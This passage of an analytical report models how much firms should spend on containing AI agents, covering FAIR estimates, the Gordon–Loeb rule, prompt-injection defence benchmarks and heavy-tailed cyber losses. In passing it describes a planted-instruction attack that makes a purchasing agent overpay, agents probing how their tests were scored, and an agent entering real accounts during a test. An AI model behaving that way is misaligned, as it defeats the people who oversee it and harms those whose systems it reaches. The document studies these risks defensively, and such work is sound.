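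Some of these inputs are easy to obtain, such as the number of actions an agent takes each day and the number of records it can reach. If the agent can reach 500,000 personal records and each exposed record costs $150, a full breach costs $75 million. The probability that an agent's action causes a loss is much harder to find, and the article's main worked example uses an assumed value.

In that example, an agent scans 500 suppliers a day and emails them about security flaws. The article assumes that 0.5% of scans produce a harmful email and that each one costs $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. It calculates 2.5 harmful emails a week and an annual loss of $6 million to $12 million. But 0.5% of 500 daily scans is 2.5 emails a day, which would mean a loss of about $46 million to $228 million a year at the article's assumed costs.

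The proposed controls cost $80,000 and supposedly reduce the yearly loss to under $50,000, mainly because a person must approve each email. That estimate assumes the reviewer catches almost every harmful email. If the reviewer missed one in twenty, the remaining loss would be at least $2.3 million a year.

A second example is a marketing agent that can read customer data but cannot contact anyone. The article estimates that one misuse of this access would lose $200,000, but does not show where the figure comes from. Neither example includes a simulation or a loss exceedance curve. No published FAIR analysis of an AI agent appears to use measured failure rates and losses, so the method has not yet been properly tested in this field.

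The FAIR Institute has a separate model of how controls work together, the FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM), which sorts controls into three groups. Loss event controls act on the loss directly, and the institute's *FAIR Cyber Risk Management Framework* (2025) divides them into prevention, detection and response. Variance management controls prevent, find and correct departures from the intended state. Decision support controls help managers make choices that fit the organisation's goals.

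Variance management matters a great deal for containment, because a sandbox protects nothing if someone has set it up wrongly, as happened in Anthropic's incidents. Suppose a correctly configured sandbox halves the running example's 10% chance of failure, but staff leave it misconfigured, and therefore useless, a tenth of the time. The overall chance of failure is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10%, or 5.5%. With an average loss of $20 million, a check that caught every misconfiguration would reduce expected losses by $100,000 a year.

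Wan, in *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM*, applies the second group to the agents' own decisions. Wan concedes that this is difficult because no fixed rule determines when an agent's decision counts as a variance, and someone's disagreement with it is not enough. Wan's example, in which agents approve consumer credit at the checkout, contains no numbers. FAIR-CAM is easier to apply to a sandbox because staff can write down its correct settings in advance.

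### How the maximum sets the budget

The average of a PERT distribution is (minimum + 4 × most likely + maximum)/6. With a minimum of $5 million, a most likely value of $8 million and a maximum of $100 million, the average is $22.8 million. If the analyst raises the maximum to $1 billion and changes nothing else, the average becomes $172.8 million. Under the running example's spending curve, the best budget then rises from $0.57 million to $2.44 million.

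So the budget depends heavily on the number the analyst knows least about. If the true average is $172.8 million and the firm budgets for $22.8 million, its total cost is about $3.3 million a year higher than necessary. If the true average is $22.8 million and the firm budgets for $172.8 million, the excess is about $1.2 million a year.

Raising the maximum also makes large losses far more common than the analyst probably intended. Someone who enters $8 million and $1 billion most likely means that failures usually cost around $8 million and could, very rarely, cost a billion. But in the resulting distribution, 61% of failures cost more than $100 million, and the median rises from about $19 million to $136 million. This happens because a PERT curve cannot have a long, thin tail. The curve also still assigns zero probability to losses above $1 billion.

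The Open Group's instructions can make the problem worse. They set the maximum at a level that the true value should exceed 5% of the time, but GoldSim's *BetaPERT Distribution*, a help page for a simulation program, explains that the program treats the maximum as an absolute limit by default. (Users can enter the 10th and 90th percentiles instead.) An analyst who follows the standard and types the result into such a program unknowingly excludes the worst 5% of losses. Such losses do occur, and the FAIR Institute's *How to Factor Worst-Case Cyber Events into Risk Analysis* cites a study of the 100 largest cyber losses over five years, in which a quarter exceeded $100 million and five reached at least $1 billion.

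The Open Group models the different forms of loss, such as response costs, fines and damaged reputation, as statistically independent, which thins the tail further. If each of these three had a 5% chance of being extreme, all three would be extreme together in only 1 failure in 8,000. But a disaster tends to raise all of them at once, and if they always moved together, all three would be extreme in 1 failure in 20.

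### Other distributions and separate scenarios

FAIR also works with distributions other than the PERT. The Open Group recommends a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit, when large losses are possible. Some analysts use a Pareto distribution, which has an even heavier tail. In the following table, the lognormal has a 5% chance of a loss below $5 million and a 5% chance of a loss above $100 million. The Pareto has a minimum loss of $5 million and the same 5% chance of a loss above $100 million.

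| Distribution of the loss | Average ($ million) | Share of failures over $100 million | Share of failures over $1 billion | Best budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT, maximum $100 million | 22.8 | 0% | 0% | 0.57 |
| PERT, maximum $1 billion | 172.8 | 61% | 0% | 2.44 |
| Lognormal | 33.9 | 5% | 0.0015% | 0.80 |
| Pareto | Infinite | 5% | 0.5% | None |

The lognormal is a clear improvement because it peaks at about $10 million, close to the analyst's most likely value, and allows for extreme losses without making them common. But although the lognormal and the Pareto both give a 5% chance of a loss above $100 million, the Pareto's probability of a loss above $1 billion is more than 300 times the lognormal's. An expert's range doesn't provide enough information to choose between them. The Pareto here has a tail index of exactly 1, so its average is infinite and the spending formula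 gives no answer.

Another remedy is to leave the ordinary scenario unchanged and analyse catastrophe separately. This fits the Open Group's general advice to keep scenarios narrow, and it avoids distorting the estimated cost of common failures. However, in the same standard the Open Group advises analysts to select probable scenarios and avoid "speculative, highly improbable ones", and an analyst who follows that advice strictly will never write the catastrophe scenario.

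The probability of a catastrophe is also hard to estimate. Suppose the firm adds a $20 billion catastrophe to the $100 million PERT case, and spending reduces both risks in the same proportion. The best budget is $0.61 million if the catastrophe has a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000, $0.96 million at 1 in 10,000, and $2.84 million at 1 in 1,000. Modeling the catastrophe as a separate scenario exposes disagreement about its probability, which a PERT maximum would hide, but doesn't resolve it. The calculation also still assumes the firm is risk-neutral, even about losses that would ruin it.

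### How accurate expert estimates are

People who estimate uncertain quantities tend to be overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. The average official would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and careful analysis might produce better estimates.

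The evidence on ranges is closer to what FAIR requires. The US Government Accountability Office warns in *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* that expert opinion has covered only 60% to 85% of possible outcomes. *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) tested a commercial course by Douglas Hubbard's company, whose methods the Open Group's standard draws on. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts estimated the populations of cities before and after three to four hours of training, giving ranges meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time. Across both tests, the ranges contained it only about 56% of the time.

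The training made the analysts' ranges much better, though the published averages imply that the ranges still contained the truth less than 80% of the time. On true-or-false questions, the analysts were already too cautious before the course, and it made them more so. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered confidence in general and had not taught people to judge how much they knew. Lowering confidence may be good enough for FAIR, since people are usually overconfident when they give ranges.

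Calibration training helps much less with estimating extreme losses. Trainees learn by checking their estimates against known answers, such as city populations, but few firms have seen enough containment failures to learn the same way. Even a perfectly calibrated 90% range leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes, so an estimator could pass every calibration test without knowing whether those outcomes would cost $200 million or $20 billion.

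JP Morgan's chief information security officer told Risk.net that modelling the loss from a particular cyber event was "at best, a guess". Jones replies to this kind of criticism that FAIR aims to reduce uncertainty, not to produce a precise figure, according to the FAIR Institute's *What Is Calibrated Estimation in Cyber Risk?*. FAIR should be compared with what firms would otherwise use, which is often a risk matrix, a grid of coloured squares with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The Open Group objects that a severity of 5 is not five times a severity of 1, so multiplying such scores is meaningless. People may also disagree about what counts as "severe", and a firm cannot work out from a red square whether to spend $0.5 million or $5 million.

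The case for rough numbers is convincing for routine and large losses, because a firm can compare the numbers with its records, correct them and see whether the correction changes the budget. Mistakes are also easier to find in numbers. Anyone with a calculator can see that the FAIR Institute's supplier example confuses days and weeks, but a reader could not have checked a red square in the same way. The advantage is smaller for catastrophic losses, because the firm has no records with which to correct the estimate, and a figure such as $172.8 million looks far better founded than the guess behind it.

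## Whether containment behaves as the spending models assume

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, apply the 37% rule to human review of an AI agent's actions, automatic cut-offs and records of what the agent did. They advise an organisation to add up the expected harm from its agents' actions and spend no more than a third of that total on these controls. They consider spending more to be over-insuring. For the firm in the running example, whose figures are illustrative, the cap would be about $0.67 million.

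They calculate the harm as a product of four factors:

Expected harm = P(failure) × exposure × action authority × propagation

Exposure is how much can be lost in the system where the failure happens. Action authority is what the agent can change without human approval, and propagation is how many further steps follow before anyone notices. In one example, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's catalogue page containing planted instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. A weekly review would have caught the problem after about ten orders.

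Under this formula, money can reduce authority and propagation as well as the probability of failure. The 37% rule still holds if each extra dollar spent on a factor removes a constant or shrinking share of what remains of it. When the total budget is divided optimally, each extra dollar then also removes a constant or shrinking share of the product of the factors, so Lelarge's proof applies with expected harm in place of probability.

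Darapaneni and colleagues do not check that condition, however. They call their formula "a conceptual model, not an empirically calibrated law" and list its gaps. In a working deployment, nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action or how far errors propagate. Their account also leaves out benefits to outsiders and assumes a single organisation is in charge. A firm cannot budget a third of a quantity nobody has measured. Even with good measurements, the cap would hold only if containment behaved like the protection Gordon and Loeb had in mind.

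### Isolation comes in one piece

Gordon and Loeb assume that a firm can buy protection in small amounts, each less effective than the one before. Staff hours spent reading logs roughly fit that description, but isolation does not. If engineers close nine of a sandbox's ten routes to the internet, the agent can still use the tenth, so closing that one may achieve more than closing the other nine.

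Suppose the firm in the running example can remove the risk entirely by buying complete isolation for $1.2 million a year. Its total cost is then $1.2 million, compared with $1.5 million at the best point on the smooth curve. The firm should buy the isolation even though it costs 60% of the expected loss, and should do so at any price below $1.5 million. Willemson's counterexamples showed that budgets this large relative to the expected loss are mathematically possible, and with isolation they can result from an ordinary purchase.

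The advantage disappears if isolation leaves more than 15% of the original risk in place, or if it destroys more than $0.3 million worth of useful work a year, assuming the cheaper measures destroy none. The second condition is hard to meet, judging by a comparison in *AgentSys* (2026) that used AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions (prompt injection).

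| Defence | How it works | Test attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it from instructions | 65% | 60% |
| ProtectAI | Scans text for attacks | 93% | 41% |
| CaMeL | Prevents outside text from changing the agent's plan | 100% | 30% |

CaMeL stopped every test attack, but an agent using it completed only half as many ordinary tasks as one using Spotlighting. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL and another isolation design took ten to a hundred times as long as an undefended agent, while simple filters added little or no delay. The developers of competing defences ran both comparisons, so CaMeL might do better if others tested it.

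If we count lost tasks as spending on protection, these figures don't fit the condition for the 37% rule, which requires the share of remaining attacks removed to stay steady or shrink as spending rises. Moving from Spotlighting to ProtectAI lowers task completion by 19 percentage points and removes 81% of the attacks that were still succeeding. Moving on to CaMeL lowers it by another 11 points and removes all the rest, so the share grows. Three products on one benchmark don't establish a general curve, and real attackers will try things that the benchmark doesn't include. Still, we would expect this pattern if strong isolation can't be added gradually.

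New technology can also shift the whole curve. In *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies*, Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021) extend the Gordon–Loeb model to several periods and drop the requirement that the curve be smooth, so that protection can suddenly become more productive. They expect the best budget to fall when that happens, because the firm can get the same protection for less money.

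A firm with poor containment tools may need a larger budget when better ones arrive. In the running example, the productivity of spending, α, is 2. If it were 0.5, the firm should spend nothing extra, because even the first dollar would save no more than a dollar. As α rises from 0.5 to 2, the best budget grows from zero to $0.5 million. It starts to fall only when α rises above 2.

### The firm chooses its own exposure

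Gordon and Loeb treat the size of the possible loss as given. That is reasonable for a customer list the firm already owns, but the firm chooses how much access to give its agents. Suppose the firm in the running example halves its agents' authority and halves propagation by reviewing their work more often. If harm falls in proportion to each, as the formula from Darapaneni and colleagues implies, the average loss drops from $20 million to $5 million. Extra protection then no longer pays for itself, and the total cost falls from $1.5 million to $0.5 million. The change is worthwhile if the lost work and additional reviewing cost less than $1 million a year.

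In Choi's model, the firm chooses its deployment, n, and its security spending, d, together. It takes as given the capability of the AI, θ, the severity of losses, λ, and its own readiness to use AI, μ. Its profit is

(θ + μ)n − n²/2 − [n/(n+d)] × λnθ − d

The first term is the value of the agents' work, and n²/2 is the growing cost of fitting them into the organisation. The next term is the expected loss, which is the breach probability, n/(n+d), multiplied by the damage, λnθ. All quantities are in abstract units, not dollars.

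For any fixed deployment, the best security spending is

d* = n(√(λθ) − 1)

or zero when λθ is 1 or less. This is a Gordon–Loeb problem in different notation. The breach probability equals 1/(1+d/n), which belongs to the power family with a starting probability of 1, α = 1/n and β = 1. The unprotected loss is λnθ. Writing x for λθ, the best spending is a share (√x − 1)/x of that loss, which never exceeds a quarter and reaches a quarter at x = 4. So the 37% rule holds comfortably as long as somebody else has fixed the deployment.

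Once the firm chooses deployment too, it has to count what each additional unit costs in security. With optimal spending, that cost is 2√(λθ) − 1 per unit, including both the spending and the losses that remain. The best deployment is then

n* = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

An increase in capability raises the value of each unit one for one. It also raises the security cost of each unit, at a rate of √(λ/θ), which is greater than one whenever θ is below λ. Better AI therefore leads the firm to deploy less of it if λ is above 1 and θ is below λ. (The same condition covers the case where the firm spends nothing on security.)

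The table uses Choi's illustrative values for health care, where breaches cost about twice the average across industries. Both λ and μ are 2.

| Capability, θ | Best deployment if there were no risk | Best deployment | Best security spending | Spending as a share of unprotected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.17 | 0.49 | 21% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
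| 4 | 6.0 | 1.34 | 2.46 | 23% |

As capability rises from 0.5 to 2, the firm cuts deployment by a third, and its profit falls from 1.13 to 0.50. It would earn more by keeping the older system, a situation Choi calls the "sandboxing trap".

The result depends on more capable AI having wider authority, which is why the model makes damage proportional to θ. If a firm kept authority fixed as capability rose, deployment would never fall. Choi concedes that no existing dataset records how much authority firms give to systems of different capability, so nobody knows how many firms keep authority fixed.

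Some evidence suggests that capability also raises the probability of a breach. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes two benchmarks of agents that use outside tools, in which more capable models were more vulnerable because they were better at following malicious instructions. Choi's main model omits this effect, and including it would probably widen the range in which better AI reduces deployment.

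A security budget can satisfy the 37% rule even when the firm's overall plan is bad. In the table's third row, a firm that deployed two units instead of one would spend 2 on security, exactly a quarter of its unprotected loss. That budget would fully satisfy the Gordon–Loeb test, but the firm would make zero profit, compared with 0.50 if it deployed one unit.

### Attackers and agents that try again

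The Gordon–Loeb model holds the number of attempts fixed. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, replace the fixed threat with an attacker who responds to the defences:

1. The defender spends money to lower s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.
2. The attacker, who knows s, decides how many attempts to make. Each costs c, and a breach is worth G. After y independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − s)^y.
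3. If s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G), even one attempt is not worth its cost, and the attacker gives up.

The defender anticipates how the attacker will respond. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering s enough to stop attacks the "Price of Deterrence". They prove that the defender's best decision is always to pay that price, spend some smaller amount, or spend nothing.

The next table applies their model to the running example. The 10% is now the chance that one attempt succeeds, and the attacker can repeat attempts at will. Spending lowers that chance along the usual curve, and a breach still costs $20 million.

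| Cost of an attempt as a share of the attacker's gain | Attacker gives up when s falls to | Price of deterrence ($ million) | Expected loss with no spending ($ million) | Best budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5% | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.5 | 18.1 | 4.5 |
| 0.33% | 0.33% | 14.5 | 19.4 | 14.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 49.5 | 19.8 | 0 |

When an attempt costs 0.33% of the gain, the firm should spend $14.5 million, which is 75% of the loss it would otherwise expect. At about 0.25%, the best budget is close to the whole $20 million, which Ebel and Mitra found is possible. If attempts are any cheaper, deterrence costs more than it saves and the best budget drops to zero. The 37% rule fails here, as it does with isolation, because the last dollars before the threshold remove all the remaining risk.

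Attacks on agents appear to be cheap. Shahriar and colleagues looked at 77 studies that state what an attacker needs. In 52% of them the attacker needed only to query the model, and in another 27% the attacker needed no access to it. An outsider who plants instructions on web pages can repeat the attack very cheaply, so the lower rows of the table may be the relevant ones.

The agent itself is a harder case. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating the model inside an agent as an untrusted component and enforcing security rules in the system around it. The Hugging Face attack, which hundreds of agents joined, supports that advice.

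But one can distrust a model without believing that it weighs costs against gains as a thief would. OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to learn how their test was scored, and it is unclear what cost, if any, would have made them give up. One of Anthropic's models did stop, but because it identified the accounts it had entered as real, not because of the cost of continuing. Ebel and Mitra suggest a worst-case analysis for attackers who may be irrational, but leave it to future work. A reckless agent is probably closer to that case than to the one they solved.

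The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful for agents. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, twenty independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. But copies of one model may all try similar things against the same sandbox. If 10% is instead the chance that the sandbox has any hole, a thousand attempts will find the hole if it exists, but the overall chance of failure is still 10%. Agents that vary their methods and share what they learn probably fall between these two cases.

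A firm can also do something to its own agents that it cannot do to an outside attacker, which is to switch them off. Suppose each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, and a monitor notices half of the failed attempts and halts the agent. However persistent the agent is, its overall chance of success is 0.10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. Without the monitor, success would be nearly certain in the end. (The monitor does nothing about an attempt that succeeds the first time, so it cannot replace prevention.)

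*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) allows for this kind of spending. In its model, a defender can invest in discovery and repair, and the best policy is to add nothing, to buy enough discovery or repair to deter attacks, or to keep investing while attacks continue. A better response can improve the outcome even if compromises remain just as frequent. If no cost deters an agent, a firm that keeps running it has to plan for continued attempts, and should judge its budget by how much damage those attempts do.

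### Measuring what a defence achieves

All these calculations assume that the firm knows S, the probability of failure that remains at each level of spending. Benchmarks of agent defences instead measure the share of a fixed set of attacks that succeed. To turn that share into a yearly probability, a firm would also need to know how often real attacks happen and how they differ from those in the test. To plot S against spending, it would need to know how much money each defence costs.

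Researchers have not settled even what defences cost. In a survey of 274 papers, Shahriar and colleagues found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and more tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for. They also found that the largest group of defence studies discussed cost only in qualitative or theoretical terms, and that the overheads reported in other studies were not comparable. No defence did well on all four of robustness, coverage, overhead and scalability.

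In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), 33 of the 41 defences surveyed needed extra computing. Most could not support tasks in which the agent must decide what to do next from what it has just read. Those are often the tasks that make an agent worth having, so losing them could easily cost more than the extra computing. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) describes a further loss when overcautious defences refuse legitimate requests.

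A firm pays these costs on all its traffic, although only a small part of it consists of attacks. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences for an agent's memory on conversations without attacks. When the defences ran together, the token costs of the two that rely on a language model added up, while accuracy was no worse than with anomaly detection alone. The same experiments showed that most of a cost previously blamed on a defence had come from switching to a different model, so a firm that relied on the earlier figure would have overestimated how much to budget for the defence.

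Measuring the benefit in real use is harder because failures are rare. In the running example, the first $0.5 million cuts the yearly chance of failure from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need to follow about 430 firms with the protection and 430 without it for a year. A single firm's agents would change completely before it had enough history to measure the difference itself.

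Laboratories can run far more trials. If 30,000 test runs pass without a failure, a laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. This bound applies only to runs of the same kind, with the same model and a sandbox in the same condition. OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents both happened in tests where a safeguard was missing or misconfigured, so a clean record from properly protected runs would have been weak evidence that such incidents were unlikely.

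A rough estimate of productivity, α, is good enough if the curve has the assumed shape and the threat does not respond. In the running example, if α is 1 or 4 instead of 2, the best budget is $0.41 million or $0.46 million, respectively. A firm that spends $0.5 million in either case is at most $5,000 a year worse off than it would be with the best budget.

Errors about those two assumptions cost much more. A firm that spends $0.5 million and overlooks the $1.2 million isolation option loses $0.3 million a year. If each retry costs attackers only 1% of their gain, the same budget leaves the firm about $12 million a year worse off than paying to deter them. So before refining its estimate of α, a firm should find out whether it can remove a danger outright and whether attackers can repeat a failed attempt.

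## Heavy-tailed losses and the unstable average

So far the running example has used an average loss of $20 million per containment failure, as if the firm knew that figure. Security losses vary so much in size that a firm may never learn its average from experience. Some distributions that statisticians have fitted to such losses have no finite average.

### The Pareto distribution

The simplest heavy-tailed model is the Pareto distribution, which has a smallest possible loss, m, and a tail index, a. The probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x, where x is at least m, is

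P(X > x) = (m/x)^a

Doubling x divides this probability by 2^a. If a is 2, losses above $200 million are a quarter as common as losses above $100 million. If a is 1, they are half as common. This ratio stays the same however large x gets. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal, each further doubling makes losses rarer by a larger factor.

For a quantity that is never negative, the average equals the area under the curve P(X > x) from zero upwards. Every loss exceeds any amount below m, so the curve stays at 1 up to that point and contributes an area of m. Beyond m, the area is the integral of (m/x)^a, which is m/(a − 1) when a is greater than 1. Adding the two gives

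average = m + m/(a − 1) = am/(a − 1)

When a is 1 or less, the second area grows without limit and the average is infinite. Suppose a is 1 and m is $5 million. Losses between $20 million and $40 million are half as common as losses between $10 million and $20 million, but twice as large, so each band adds about $3.5 million to the average. Each further doubling of the loss range adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. When a is below 1, each band adds more than the one before.

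Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that real losses are bounded but argue that models with an infinite average loss often fit observed losses better than the alternatives do. The average of such data may keep rising as more losses are recorded. An analyst can make the average finite by imposing a maximum loss, but the budget then depends on that maximum, as it did with the PERT curve.

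### Similar incidents, different budgets

Suppose losses in the running example follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $5 million. The chance of a failure and the effect of spending are unchanged. All figures are illustrative.

| Tail index, a | Median loss ($ million) | Share of failures over $100 million | Average loss ($ million) | Best budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.9 | 1.1% | 15 | 0.37 |
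| 4/3 | 8.4 | 1.8% | 20 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 8.9 | 2.7% | 30 | 0.72 |
| 1.05 | 9.7 | 4.3% | 105 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0% | Infinite | None |

As a falls from 4/3 to 1.05, the median loss rises by only 15%, but the average loss rises more than fivefold and the best budget rises from $0.5 million to about $1.8 million. The last row is the Pareto case from the FAIR comparison, for which the spending formula gave no answer.

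A firm can learn very little from ordinary incidents about which row applies. Among failures that cost less than $100 million, the average loss is $12.9 million when a is 4/3 and $15.3 million when a is 1.05. Nearly all of the gap between the two overall averages comes from losses that the firm will probably never see. When a is 1.05, failures that cost more than $1 billion account for 77% of the average loss, but only 1 failure in 260 is that large, so a firm with one failure every ten years would wait about 2,600 years for one. Losses above $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy, account for 43% of the average.

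Suppose the firm has already had ten failures. If a is 1.05, there is a 64% chance that none of them cost more than $100 million. If none did, the average in the firm's records must be below the true average of $105 million. If a is 4/3, the chance that all ten cost $100 million or less is 83%. A run of modest failures is therefore only weak evidence for the lighter tail.

Overestimating a costs the firm more than underestimating it. If a is really 1.05 and the firm spends $0.5 million, its total cost is about $1.7 million a year higher than necessary. If a is really 4/3 and it spends $1.8 million, the excess is about $0.7 million a year. A risk-neutral firm that thought the two values equally likely should therefore lean towards the larger budget.

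Waiting for more data improves the average only slowly when losses are heavy-tailed. If losses have a finite variance, which for a Pareto distribution requires a to be above 2, the error in an average of n losses shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves the error. When a is between 1 and 2, the largest loss dominates the error. The largest loss typically grows in proportion to n^(1/a), so dividing by n leaves an error proportional to n^(1/a − 1). At a = 4/3, the error is proportional to n^(−1/4), and the firm needs 16 times as much data to halve it. At a = 1.05, the firm needs about two million times as much.

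When a is 1 or less, the average of the recorded losses eventually grows beyond any limit. Chen and Wang warn that Monte Carlo methods also fail in this case. A FAIR program will still print an average, because any finite set of simulated losses has one, but longer simulations will tend to produce larger averages.

### Estimating the tail index

Analysts can instead estimate a and calculate the average from it. The usual tool is Hill's estimator, which relies on a convenient property of the Pareto distribution: the natural logarithm of X/m has an average of 1/a. The analyst chooses a threshold u, takes the k losses above it, and computes

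estimate of a = 1 / (average of ln(X/u) over those k losses)

Suppose the threshold is $10 million and four losses exceed it, at $12 million, $15 million, $25 million and $60 million. The logarithms of their ratios to the threshold are 0.18, 0.41, 0.92 and 1.79. These average 0.82, so the estimate of a is 1.21. If the largest loss had been $600 million instead of $60 million, the estimate would be 0.71, which implies an infinite average loss instead of a finite one.

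Choosing the threshold is difficult because real losses usually follow a Pareto distribution only in the upper tail, if at all. A low threshold brings in ordinary losses that follow some other pattern and distort the estimate, while a high one leaves too few losses. Chen and Wang describe a rough rule of using the largest 1% to 5% of the data. They also describe the Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every possible k so that the analyst can look for a range where it stays level. The plot levels off near 0.85 for the costs of fighting wildfires in Alberta, but it never levels off for some other data.

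Specialists can use different numbers of the largest losses to estimate a tail, even with the same data. *Robust Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring via Minimum Density Power Divergence* (2025) uses the 73 largest observations from a well-known set of US insurance losses. *Weighted and Truncated Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2026) uses the 30 largest from the same set for one of its estimators. Both have to correct for policy limits, because for some of the largest losses the insurer records only the maximum it had to pay, not the full loss.

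Even when the threshold is known, a small sample gives an imprecise estimate of a. Suppose all losses follow a Pareto distribution with a known minimum of $5 million, and a firm estimates a at 4/3 from ten failures. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.28. At the upper end, the average loss is $8.9 million and the best budget is $0.17 million, while at the lower end the average is infinite. An analyst would need about 140 failures to have an 80% chance of telling 4/3 from 1.05 at the usual significance level. If only the top 5% of losses followed the Pareto distribution, the analyst would need about 2,800 failures to get 140 in the tail.

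### What the data on cyber losses show

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2010) studied the number of personal identities lost in each data breach. They estimated a tail index of 0.7 ± 0.1 and found the same distribution for organisations of different types and sizes. An index below 1 implies that the total number of identities lost grows faster than linearly with time, even if breaches happen at a steady rate.

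The cost per record may fall as breaches get larger, though. If a breach ten times as large costs only five times as much, a tail index of 0.7 for records becomes about 1 for dollar losses. An analyst who applied the 0.7 directly to a budget would then overstate how heavy the tail of the firm's losses is.

*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) examines financial losses as well as records. One of its sources, Advisen, covers more than 111,000 incidents since 2001 but gives the financial loss for only 5,789 of them. Among malicious incidents with known losses, the median loss is $150,000 and the average is $17.8 million. Eling and colleagues also found 2,123 cyber events by searching the text of another source, SAS, which lists publicly reported losses above $100,000.

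They used Hill's estimator and a second method that ranks losses by size and fits a straight line to the logarithms of rank and size. The steepness of the line gives the tail index. They preferred the second method because it had less bias in their simulations, and they let an algorithm choose the threshold. Their preferred estimates for financial losses are:

| Data | Losses in the tail sample | Tail index | 95% interval |
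|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious incidents | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent incidents | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 |
| SAS, malicious incidents | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 |
| SAS, negligent incidents | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have an infinite average in most cases. The estimates support this conclusion, but only one of the four intervals lies entirely below 1. For the firm in the running example, the interval in the last row is consistent with anything from a budget of about $0.3 million to no finite answer. The intervals are wide because only a few dozen of the thousands of incidents provide useful losses for these estimates.

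The estimates for records were lower than those for money, and some depended heavily on the threshold. For accounts affected by negligence in the Advisen data, one algorithm kept 2,055 observations and gave an index of 0.38, while another kept 27 and gave 0.74.

Eling and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Woods and others that found thinner tails, with a gamma distribution fitting better. The gamma is strongly skewed but not heavy-tailed, and its average is always finite. Woods and colleagues inferred the loss distribution from prices that insurers had filed with regulators. Policies limit what an insurer pays, so these prices may contain little information about the largest losses.

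Reviewers disagree about what Eling and Wirfs (2019) found. Chen and Wang cite it for cyber tail indices between 0.6 and 0.7. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Will Catastrophic Cyber-Risk Aggregation Thrive in the IoT Age?*, list it among studies that found cyber losses to be less heavy-tailed than people generally believe. They add that the data are too poor for such findings to be definitive.

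The newest evidence comes from insurance claims. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find claims from 2020 to 2024 that arose from a shared event, such as a faulty software update that hit many companies. They found more than 150 events with at least two victims. Because insured losses exclude amounts above policy limits, the researchers measured each event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims they had from that year. The four events already known to have cost around $1 billion or more all ranked in the top ten.

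Henderson and colleagues' best-fitting Pareto tail has an index of 0.74. (They report an exponent of 1.74, but that describes the density, which falls one power faster than the probability of exceeding a given size.) A statistical test found the Pareto tail plausible. A lognormal distribution, which has a finite average, fitted slightly better, but not significantly. They kept the Pareto tail because they wanted a worst-case estimate.

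From this fit they project that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data would happen about once in 206 years and cost around $200 billion. They find this reassuring because insurers have survived natural disasters of that size. But the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate is 621 years. The projections also imply that the rarest events add the most to the average annual loss. If losses grow in proportion to victims, as they assume, a $2 billion event every 4.2 years costs about $0.5 billion a year, a $200 billion event every 206 years costs about $1 billion a year, and a $2 trillion event every 906 years costs about $2.2 billion a year.

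Together, these studies put the tail index for cyber losses near 1, but it is unclear whether it is above or below 1. This matters because the budget is most sensitive to the index near 1.

None of these studies has a separate category for AI agents. Analysts also cannot apply Hill's estimator to the few containment failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, because the estimator requires the size of each loss and most of those sizes are unknown.

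A firm could borrow a tail index from other cyber losses, but it would have to guess which way to adjust it. Many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, which would make very large losses more common. Restricting what the agents can reach could have the opposite effect. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest possible breach grew faster than the organisation's size, so an organisation ten times as large could lose about twenty times as many identities. Agents with wide access might show a similar pattern, though nobody appears to have measured it.

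### Why pooling can make matters worse

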